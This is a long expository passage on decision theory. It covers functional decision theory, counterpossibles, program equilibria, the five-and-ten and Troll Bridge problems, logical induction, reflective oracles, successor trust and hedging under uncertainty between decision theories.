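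This is a reasonable answer to the charge that FDT is uniquely indeterminate, but it leaves open what these beliefs are about. They can't just be about what the agent would expect on learning its own output. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. An agent that learned that its procedure outputs one-boxing would become more confident that it lacks the gene and that the box is full. If it acted on this, it would be following a version of EDT, but FDT is supposed to recommend taking both boxes here, just as it recommends smoking in the lesion case.

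MacAskill makes a related complaint. A predictor might beat chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. She isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. The case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method, so he thinks FDT loses much of its appeal if it recommends one-boxing only when the predictor uses certain methods.

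He also describes a series of cases in which something like a lesion gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

Degrees of dependence remove most of the strangeness from this jump. Let s be the agent's credence that the prediction depends on its output, in which case it is right 99% of the time. Otherwise, the contents of the box don't depend on the output at all. One-boxing is then better by

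s × $980,000 − $1,000

The advice changes when s is about 0.001, but the values change smoothly, and the options are equally good at the crossing point. Demski notes that any theory based on expected value changes its advice when one option overtakes another. A small change in the causal structure can also change CDT's advice.

With such a low threshold, though, an agent should take one box even if it is only 1% confident that the prediction depends on its output. This is odd, because the agent could be that confident about a fairly crude predictor. And if MacAskill is right that there is no fact about whether the two processes compute the same function, it is unclear what s is a credence in.

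Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms but don't provide one. FDT needs it because a good but imperfect model of the agent should still affect what FDT recommends.

### Supposing that a function has another output

Even if we agreed on every place where f is computed, the agent would still have to suppose that f gives A on x when it may in fact give B. If f is a fixed mathematical function, its output on x couldn't have been different, so if f gives B, the agent is supposing something impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of a good theory of these conditionals the main disadvantage of FDT compared with CDT.

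Schwarz points out that mathematicians often suppose impossible things, but usually to derive a contradiction. If the agent reasoned that way, anything would follow from a false claim about its output. It could conclude that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest world where 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336, and finds that its laws of nature are so different that it contains no atoms.

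Schwarz also asks how much else should stay fixed when we suppose that the function one-boxes. The same function handles many different problems. If the supposition also changed what it does in those, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an alternative in which the agent supposes that it uses a different function. They reject it because the predictor predicted the actual function. To keep the prediction in line with the act, the agent would also have to suppose that everyone who predicts the actual function predicts it as if it behaved like the new one, which seems to bring back the impossible supposition.

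Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks this is too pessimistic. His argument relies on an ambiguity in "the agent's algorithm". The phrase can refer to the particular function the agent actually uses, whose outputs couldn't have been different, or to whatever function the agent would be using in the imagined situation, and the agent could have used another. The same distinction applies to prices. If bread costs $3, "if the price of bread were $4" describes an ordinary possibility, but "if 3 were 4" does not, even though 3 is the price of bread in dollars.

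On the second reading, the supposition is ordinary. If the agent had used a function that takes one box, a predictor who studied the agent would have studied that function and would probably have filled the box. Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that this reading gives FDT's advocates the answers they want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent should suppose it is the kind of agent that chooses A.

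This reading works less well for the twin prisoner's dilemma, which isn't among Kocurek's examples. If the agent had used a different function, its twin would have used it too only if something links their designs, such as a shared template. Yudkowsky and Soares also want FDT to apply when two species on opposite sides of the universe arrive at the same decision theory independently. If one species had used a different theory, there is no reason to think the other would have used it too.

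The second reading also doesn't suit an agent that is certain which function it uses and would remain certain under the supposition. Kocurek says people rarely meet this condition, since they have little access to how they make decisions. But a program that can read its own source code may meet it, and such programs were a large part of the reason for developing FDT.

For these agents, Kocurek proposes treating the impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. Someone who says that there would be nine planets if Pluto were a planet is using "planet" more broadly, not imagining another object in the sky. In the same way, an agent can consider interpretations of its terms on which "f gives one-boxing on x" is true, and check what else is true on those interpretations. This also answers Schwarz's worry that supposing an impossibility would break the laws of probability. The agent may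 use "not" in a nonstandard way while supposing this, but the theorist who describes its credences keeps the ordinary "not" and finds that the credences still obey those laws.

Kocurek admits this isn't a complete theory, because there are far too many possible interpretations and context has to determine which are reasonable. An agent could reinterpret the name of its own function and leave the name of the predictor's unchanged. To rule this out, it would already need to know that the two names should change together, which is the dependence it was trying to work out.

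### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a simpler case, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets $1,000,000. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1,000, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The equilibrium doesn't depend on FDT, because the text a player submits causally affects what the other program does.

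Checking whether two programs have identical text is easy, but it is a very strict test. Two people who independently had the same idea would probably format their code differently, so their programs would defect against each other.

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues replaced this test with one based on proof. Their program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, implies that two such programs cooperate even if their source code differs.

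| Other program | Identical-text program | Proof-seeking program |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Copy with a renamed variable | Defects | Cooperates |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects |

Neither test picks out exactly the programs that compute the same function. The first rejects a copy that differs only in the name of a variable. The second accepts a program that always cooperates, even though that program has very little in common with the one running the test, which would earn an extra $1,000 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues also describe a program that avoids this by checking how its opponent plays against a program that always defects.

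No program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function, so a real agent following FDT would have to rely on tests that sometimes miss a twin. This may matter less than it seems, because an agent using the proof-based test can learn what another program will do without first establishing that the two are the same.

### Bomb

Even an agent that knows exactly where its function is computed may get terrible advice. In MacAskill's Bomb case, the agent has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person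 in the universe and will never face another predictor.

CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's function gave Left, the simulation would have given Left too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes this reasoning as "changing the past".

The advice makes sense when considered in advance. Suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing L dollars. An agent that would take Left even on seeing the bomb loses L only if the predictor makes a mistake, so its average loss is L ÷ 10²⁴. An agent that would take Right loses about $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless L is more than 10²⁶ dollars. But MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain what each option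 will bring to choose the best one. FDT violates this principle because it advises taking Left even after the agent has seen the bomb and read the note.

A comment below MacAskill's post points out that he doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, its input differs from the real agent's, so the function can return Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one. The predictor will then expect Left, and the agent will almost always pay nothing. If the predictor makes a mistake, the agent will see the bomb, choose Right and pay $100. An updateless agent would adopt this policy and never burn. The case therefore works against FDT only if the simulated agent also sees the bomb.

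Demski's main reply, in the same discussion, is that a decision problem needs a "construction", a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do across all the cases the construction can produce. MacAskill's description of the predictor implies that other outcomes were possible, so Demski thinks we can insist on counting them. On this view, starting the problem after the agent has seen the bomb leaves out nearly all the cases in which taking Left turns out well.

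MacAskill objected to judging choices by the agent's prior. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then tried both kinds and prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees that they should, but replies that the prior supports the same choice, because the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever sandwich turns out to taste better. In most ordinary cases, judging policies by the prior gives the same advice as updating. The advice differs when something else, such as a prediction, depends on what the agent would do after a different observation.

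Schwarz takes MacAskill's side in a similar case, where an agent can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend not to target people they expect to refuse. Schwarz replies that the agent is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't an option. A commenter on his post objects that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent who would refuse can't be in this situation at all. But Schwarz assumes a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes, and MacAskill's predictor makes them too. The situation is therefore possible, and a decision theory should give a sensible recommendation for it.

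In Bomb, finding the bomb and the note is improbable only for an agent who would take Left, which happens to her about once in a trillion trillion games. An agent who would take Right should expect to find them, because the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen her choice. Demski can therefore say that FDT's followers almost never face the problem as MacAskill states it, and that agents who take Right pay $100 nearly every time. As with counterfactual mugging, this explains why someone would want to be an agent who takes Left. But an agent who does find the bomb can see that taking Left will kill her and that the $100 it saves will be no use to her.

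## Agents that reason about their own source code

Functional decision theory asks an agent to suppose that its program has an output it may not have. A program that can read and prove things about its own code can get this supposition badly wrong, even when nobody is predicting its behavior.

### The five-and-ten problem

A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It has the full text of its own code and of a second program that describes its surroundings, which pays 5 if the first program takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. It decides as follows:

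1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the five.
3. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

This looks harmless, but if the program searches for long enough, it takes the five.

The trouble is that in formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the program takes the five, then "if I take the ten, I get 0" is true, and so is "if I take the ten, I get a million". Let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". A proof of S would make the program take the five, which would make S true.

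This isn't yet a proof of S, but Löb's theorem supplies one. The theorem, from 1955, is about formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. With □ for "is provable",

□(□P → P) → □P

One might expect a system to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for every P, since its proofs are supposed to be reliable. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for statements it can prove anyway. The argument then runs:

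1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The program finds it and takes the five.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true too.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. This follows from the text of the two programs, so the first program's own formal system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.

Every step is valid, so thinking for longer won't reveal a mistake. Limiting the length of proofs may not help either, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. The same kind of reasoning lets two programs that search for proofs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

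The program takes the five partly because it looks first for reasons to take it. If it instead acted on the shortest proof it found about both options, it would take the ten, because it is easy to prove what each bill is worth. But in a less predictable environment, the proof of what each option yields gets longer, while the spurious proof hardly grows.

People don't have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the ten might think she would have to be blind to take the five. This belief is odd but harmless, because it is about the worse option. The program, however, has an equally odd belief about the better option and never tests it.

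### Doing the opposite of what one has proved

One repair, known as the chicken rule, makes the program take an option immediately if it ever proves that it won't take that option. The argument for S then fails at step 2. The program can prove from the code of its surroundings that taking the ten pays 10. If it also proved that taking the ten pays 0, it could prove that it doesn't take the ten, and the rule would then make it take the ten.

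A program that uses probabilities can follow a similar rule by taking any option to which it assigns probability zero. This also avoids the division by zero that occurs in EDT when an agent is certain of its choice.

Another repair is exploration, where the agent picks an option at random in, say, one round in a hundred. An agent that plays many similar games will then learn how much each bill is worth. It mustn't be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about the others.

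An agent can still learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. If it steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may overlook this, and the agent profits from the theft. But nobody would hire it if stealing were its normal policy.

Being slightly unsure of what it will do isn't enough for the agent, either. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do other foolish things too. If this is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

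### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a case in which both repairs fail. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In one version, the agent is certain of everything it can prove and uses the chicken rule, which means it crosses if its credence in crossing is zero and otherwise chooses the option with the higher expected value. The troll treats the chicken rule as a bad reason to cross.

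The agent can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing gets me −10.
2. Crossing then has a lower expected value than staying, so if I cross, it must be because of the chicken rule.
3. In that case, the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing gets me −10, then crossing does get me −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing gets me −10.

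So it stays where it is. If it had crossed because crossing looked better, the bridge would have held.

The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it would stay put even if an explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit. Caution would be reasonable if the agent were weighing a real risk, though with a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would still be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and the agent should cross.

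Random exploration fails if the troll also treats exploring as a bad reason to cross. An agent that learns from experience and also looks for proofs may cross safely for many rounds, earning 10 each time, until it finds the argument against crossing and stops. A simple reinforcement learner that doesn't look for proofs can do better, because it keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge.

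Anyone who defends the agent by saying that only an agent with faulty logic would cross is treating crossing as a symptom of a fault it doesn't cause, like smoking in the smoking lesion problem. A chess player who reasoned this way could reject a good move because only a lunatic would make it, and a lunatic would play the rest of the game badly, when she has to work out what the move leads to before she can judge whether it is mad.

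The troll is contrived, since it punishes the agent for its reasons and not just its act, and perhaps no theory can do well against every such opponent. If so, the agent can be excused for losing the 10, but its certainty about the explosion would still be a mistake.

### A button named by a digit

Proof is of little help with most mathematical questions, because an agent has to act before it can settle them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we need to look at the coin, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we can work it out by reasoning alone.

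Ordinary probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If that digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", so an agent that obeys the rule must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is almost certainly too remote to compute. We can turn their example into a test of description invariance. Suppose there are two buttons, numbered 0 and 1, and button 1 releases $1 while button 0 releases nothing. An attendant who knows the digit offers the agent a choice between taking 60 cents and having him press the button whose number matches the digit.

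| | Digit is 1 | Digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button the digit names | $1 | $0 |
| Take the 60 cents | $0.60 | $0.60 |

One of these columns is mathematically impossible, but the agent can't tell which. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the button is worth 50 cents and it should take the 60 cents.

Suppose the digit is in fact 1. "Press the button the digit names" and "press button 1" are then provably the same option, yet the agent values the first at 50 cents and the second at $1. The agent doesn't know they are the same, just as the history student didn't know that Cicero was Tully.

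The excuse doesn't cover every pair of descriptions. "Press the button the digit names" and "avoid the button the digit doesn't name and press the other one" clearly describe the same action, whatever the digit is. An agent that valued the first at 50 cents and the second at 55 cents would be making a mistake it could easily correct.

An agent would need unlimited computation to follow a rule that all provably equivalent options must have equal value. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes this objection to standard probability theory, which gives logically equivalent statements equal probability.

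### A market in mathematical claims

What should a limited reasoner's credences look like, then? Garrabrant and colleagues' answer is to treat them as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents represents a credence of 0.4. Three things happen each day:

1. A slow but reliable process publishes some more theorems, like mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database.
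2. Traders, which are computer programs, look at the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. Their running time may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the number of days.
3. The reasoner sets its prices and has to trade at them.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't. We value its holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood to statements that is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems published so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if none of these traders can exploit it.

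For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a proof appears on day 100. A trader that buys a share every day has risked about $50 by then. After that, it makes a guaranteed 50 cents a day forever, so these prices fail the test.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once "A or B" is published, at least one set of shares must be worth $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proven statements would price their provability rather than their truth.

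Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run a logical inductor. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single one, and sets prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. Even a statement like "my price today is below 50 cents" gets a price. If traders could respond to the exact price, they would all buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above, so no price would work. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. The traders then switch gradually from buying to selling, and at some price they do neither, much as the man in the Death in Damascus problem settles between choosing one city and choosing the other.

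Over time, the price of each statement settles, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. Theorems end up at $1, contradictions at $0, and equivalent statements at equal prices. To see why, suppose a statement A costs 40 cents and its double negation, "it is not the case that not-A", costs 45. A trader can buy one share of the first, sell one of the second, and make 5 cents whether or not A is true. If the gap never closed, the trader could repeat this every day and make unlimited profits.

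A logical inductor also learns patterns long before anyone proves the individual cases. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor eventually becomes confident of this for each new input without waiting for the program to finish. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant decimal digit being 7.

But all of this holds only in the long run. The test rules out unlimited profits but allows any finite loss, so a logical inductor could set absurd prices for the first million days and still pass. The definition does not guarantee how well it will do on any particular day. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

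A bounded agent therefore can't be expected to satisfy description invariance fully at any particular time. It is fair to expect it to value two options equally once it knows they are equivalent, to learn from repeated mistakes, and to avoid losing money to someone who knows no more than it does. If the attendant knows the digit is 0 and sells the agent the digit's button for 49 cents, the agent loses money because it lacks that fact. But if he buys the button from the agent under one easy description and sells it back for more under another, the agent loses money because its own prices are inconsistent.

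### From credences to choices

A logical inductor assigns credences to mathematical statements but doesn't make decisions. An agent could use those credences to choose the option with the highest expected utility. But if it always takes $5 over $10, bets about what would happen if it took the $10 are never settled, so its credences about that may stay wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues report that this approach fails for reasons like this. Random exploration would help, but they don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

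They use a simpler problem to show why perfect logical knowledge wouldn't help either. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that chose deterministically and knew every logical truth would know its own choice in advance. If it was going to choose A, B would pay 1 and it should choose B instead, but if it was going to choose B, B would pay 0 and A would be better.

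Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction by letting some answers be random. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed them in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if that program consults the oracle itself. The oracle answers yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is higher than the given probability and no if it is lower. If it equals the given probability, the answer may be random.

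Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. A definite yes would make it output 0 and a definite no would make it output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes or no at random with equal chances, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

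Agents that maximise expected utility with a reflective oracle can reason about each other without an infinite regress. They reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both therefore take the $1,000. No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, so the theory describes ideal reasoners and is of little help to those with limited time.

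Oesterheld and colleagues start from learning instead. Their agent faces a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" meets two conditions:

1. Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
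2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it by following its advice. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised in total.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among hypotheses before every decision. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that keeps bidding more than it earns runs out of money, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance so that it can bid again.

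This solves the five-and-ten problem when the agent faces it repeatedly. Suppose the ten gives a reward of 1 and the five gives 0.5. If the agent keeps taking the five and estimating 0.5, it has to test the hypothesis "take the ten and expect 1", which predicts a higher reward. The prediction is correct every time, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. It ends up taking the ten in nearly every round, without needing to know what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

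In a series of choices between remote binary digits of π and a sure amount, the agent learns to take the digit when the sure amount is below 0.5 and the sure amount when it is above 0.5. In the problem with options A and B, it learns to take A, because B yields nothing whenever the agent tries it.

The agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees every choice, including exploratory ones, because the opaque box is then empty whenever the agent takes both. The reinforcement learner that drifted towards taking both boxes faced a predictor that knew only how often the learner took one box.

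Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. But they can also settle on outcomes only slightly better for both than mutual defection. The theory doesn't determine which outcome they reach, and like logical induction, it guarantees nothing about any single decision. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could also give the agent the coherent beliefs of a logical inductor.

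### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem causes another problem when an agent builds its own replacement. Suppose an agent takes only actions it can prove are safe, and it wants a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check every future action in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe.

To vouch for a successor that uses the same formal system, an agent has to prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" for statements P that it hasn't yet proved. Löb's theorem rules this out. A system that could do it for every P could do it for "0 = 1", and would then be able to prove 0 = 1. The agent can vouch for a successor that uses a weaker system, but the successor after that needs a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle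 in 2013.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent may be able to trust a successor without being certain that its proofs are sound. Logical inductors already come to trust their own future beliefs more than their current ones.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove some first results for updateless agents that maximise expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its successor if it wouldn't choose to modify the successor when it could. They assume a fair environment, meaning that the payoff depends on an agent's behaviour and not on the code that produces it. This is close to description invariance but goes further, because a robot that rewires itself and one that only pretends to would get the same payoff if they behaved alike, even though they are doing physically different things.

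In a fair environment, an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, since a policy that behaves the same way without rewriting is just as good. But real agents have to leave some decisions for later, and Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen every future action doesn't need to trust anyone.

An agent that follows an earlier version of updateless decision theory chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and before the second press somebody erases its memory of the first and tells it that this is the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its credence that the other press is red is r, red is worth 5r and green is worth 10(1 − r), so it presses red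 whenever r is above 2/3, and would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues assume that failures like this don't happen. They can then prove that the agent has no reason to change one of its later responses, even if it doesn't know what that response will be. The agent must know that it will make the later choice by the same rule, and it must value that choice as highly as if it already knew what the best one was. The second condition is a lot to ask, and they compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

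Limited computation makes this even harder. An updateless agent acts on its earliest credences, but if the agent is a logical inductor, those credences can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has worked out since, unless it has a reason not to. They illustrate this with a new version of counterfactual mugging. The agent can pay $10 if a coin lands heads, and it gets $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

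If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the best policy is to use them to estimate the chance of heads, h, and to pay if 100(1 − h) is more than 10h, that is, if h is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, but they don't yet have a satisfactory account of what counts as an observation when an agent has only been thinking.

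## Uncertainty about which decision theory to follow

An agent could work out everything about its own code and still not know which decision theory is correct. Someone who has read the arguments about Newcomb's problem might end up 80% confident in CDT and 20% confident in EDT, and she would still have to decide whether to take one box or two.

She could follow the theory she finds more likely and take both. Or she could hedge, as people do when they carry an umbrella on a day that will probably stay dry. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that her choice should reflect her credence in each theory, an idea that Nozick had raised briefly in 1993. An earlier version, by MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, gives the rule as

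M(A) = Σ Cr(D) × V_D(A)

where D runs over the decision theories and V_D(A) is the value of option A according to D.

In the standard problem, EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. If e is the agent's credence in EDT and the rest goes to CDT, one-boxing is better when

e × $979,000 > (1 − e) × $1,000

which is true once e passes 1/980, or about 0.1%. With a credence of 20% in EDT, one-boxing is ahead by $195,000. Even someone 99% confident in CDT should take one box.

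### Reasons to hedge

MacAskill's main evidence is that intuitions about Newcomb's problem change with the stakes. In one case, the transparent box contains a stick of gum, and the opaque box contains a cure for a million children if the predictor expected one-boxing. Taking both boxes for the gum seems crazy. In another case, the transparent box contains a cure for a million children, and the opaque box contains the same cure plus a stick of gum if the predictor expected one-boxing. Leaving the transparent box behind seems just as crazy. EDT recommends taking one box in both cases and CDT recommends taking two, so neither theory fits both intuitions. An agent who gives each theory some credence would take one box in the first case and both in the second. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) also reports an experiment in which more people took one box when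 EDT had more at stake.

Another possible explanation for taking one box in the gum case is that people can't quite believe their choice has no effect on the contents. MacAskill replies that he would have the same intuition if the gum were replaced with the lives of ten thousand children. To explain that, he would have to suspect there was at least about a 1% chance that his choice affected the contents.

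MacAskill and colleagues add two arguments that don't depend on huge stakes. In the first, the transparent box holds $980,000, and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a 99% accurate predictor expected one-boxing. Under EDT, both options are worth $990,000, but under CDT, two-boxing is worth $980,000 more. If an agent who is 90% confident in EDT takes both boxes, she loses nothing by EDT's standards and may gain a lot by CDT's, so it seems clear that she should take both.

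In the second argument, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Reading it costs $5, and lives depend on the choice of boxes. According to EDT, taking one box is better than paying $5 and then taking one, and according to CDT the same is true of taking two. Yet refusing to spend $5 seems reckless, and that judgment makes sense only if uncertainty about the theories affects what the agent should do.

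MacAskill also uses hedging to explain why many people want to smoke in the smoking lesion problem but refuse to press the button that kills all psychopaths. If EDT has r times as much at stake as CDT, an agent should follow EDT when her credence in it is above 1/(1 + r). He puts r at about 99 in Newcomb's problem, after allowing for the diminishing value of money, at about 10 for the lesion, and above 99 for the button. The thresholds are about 1% for Newcomb's problem, about 9% for the lesion, and less than 1% for the button. Someone with a credence of 5% in EDT would therefore take one box, smoke, and not press the button.

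If that is why people refuse to press, their refusal doesn't count against CDT. MacAskill concludes that decision-theoretic uncertainty strengthens the case for CDT. But the explanation fits only people who find EDT very unlikely. Many people are fairly sure that one-boxing is right and would still smoke. Hedging between EDT and CDT can't explain that combination, though it makes sense if they really believe something like FDT.

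Nozick himself thought that both ways of calculating value were legitimate and that the weights should measure how much force each one has. MacAskill objects that nothing then explains why the weights are what they are, whereas credences need no further explanation.

### Putting the theories on one scale

The 0.1% threshold assumes that a dollar counts the same under EDT as under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the theories differ only in which probabilities they use. A decision theory is a rule for acting on the values an agent already has, so each outcome should have the same value under both theories.

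A causal decision theorist may reply that the $979,000 measures only how welcome the news would be, and that she has no reason to count news in the same units as results. One way to give the theories equal influence is to rescale each one's values so that the gap between its best and worst options is 1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing then gets 1 and two-boxing gets 0 under EDT, and the reverse under CDT, so one-boxing is better only if e is above 50%. With only two options, the agent always follows the theory she finds more likely, whatever the stakes.

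Equal ranges have a serious drawback, which is that adding an option nobody would take can change the threshold. Suppose the agent may also walk away with nothing. Under EDT, taking one box, taking both and walking away are worth $990,000, $11,000 and $0. Under CDT, if she thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, they are worth $500,000, $501,000 and $0. After dividing by the new ranges, one box is better than two by 979/990 ≈ 0.989 under EDT, and worse by 1/501 ≈ 0.002 under CDT. The threshold therefore drops from 50% to 0.2%.

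Another way is to scale each theory's values so that they have the same variance, a measure of spread, across the options. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) has a chapter based on Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord's work on statistical methods. If every listed option counts equally, the result can change when an option is split as well as when one is added. Suppose the agent can reach for the boxes at any of 100 moments, and we list each moment as a separate option. Most of the options now differ by only $1,000 under CDT, so its values are less spread out, and equalising the variances magnifies the differences that remain.

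| Options listed | Same dollar scale | Equal ranges | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, two boxes | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| The same, plus walking away | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 ways to take one, 100 ways to take two, plus walking away | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

*The credence in EDT above which one-boxing is better than two-boxing.*

An agent with 1% credence in EDT who equalised variances would take one box in the second row and two in the third, although the moment makes no difference to anything. This clearly violates description invariance. She could avoid the violation by making the 100 versions share the weight of the original option, but she would then need a rule for when two options are versions of the same one.

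With equal ranges, her choice also depends on whether she sees one decision or two. Suppose she faces both cases with the cures and the gum at once, as in MacAskill's Four-box Predictor, and is 60% confident in EDT. If she rescales each case separately, she follows EDT in both and leaves the cure in the second transparent box. If she treats them as a single choice among four combinations, she leaves the gum but takes the transparent cure. Neither theory recommends that combination, but MacAskill thinks it is the only safe choice. On a shared scale, she would choose it however she divided the problem.

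The shared scale therefore keeps advice the same under redescription much better than the other two do. But it lets one theory dominate whenever more is at stake according to that theory, which critics consider unfair. MacAskill and colleagues compare this with choosing between total and average utilitarianism, which judge a population by its total or its average welfare. If the two theories are scaled to agree about a world with one person, more is at stake according to total utilitarianism in every larger world. MacAskill and colleagues reply that EDT doesn't always win on the shared scale. For example, it can lose if the opaque box is made less valuable.

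### A smaller prize

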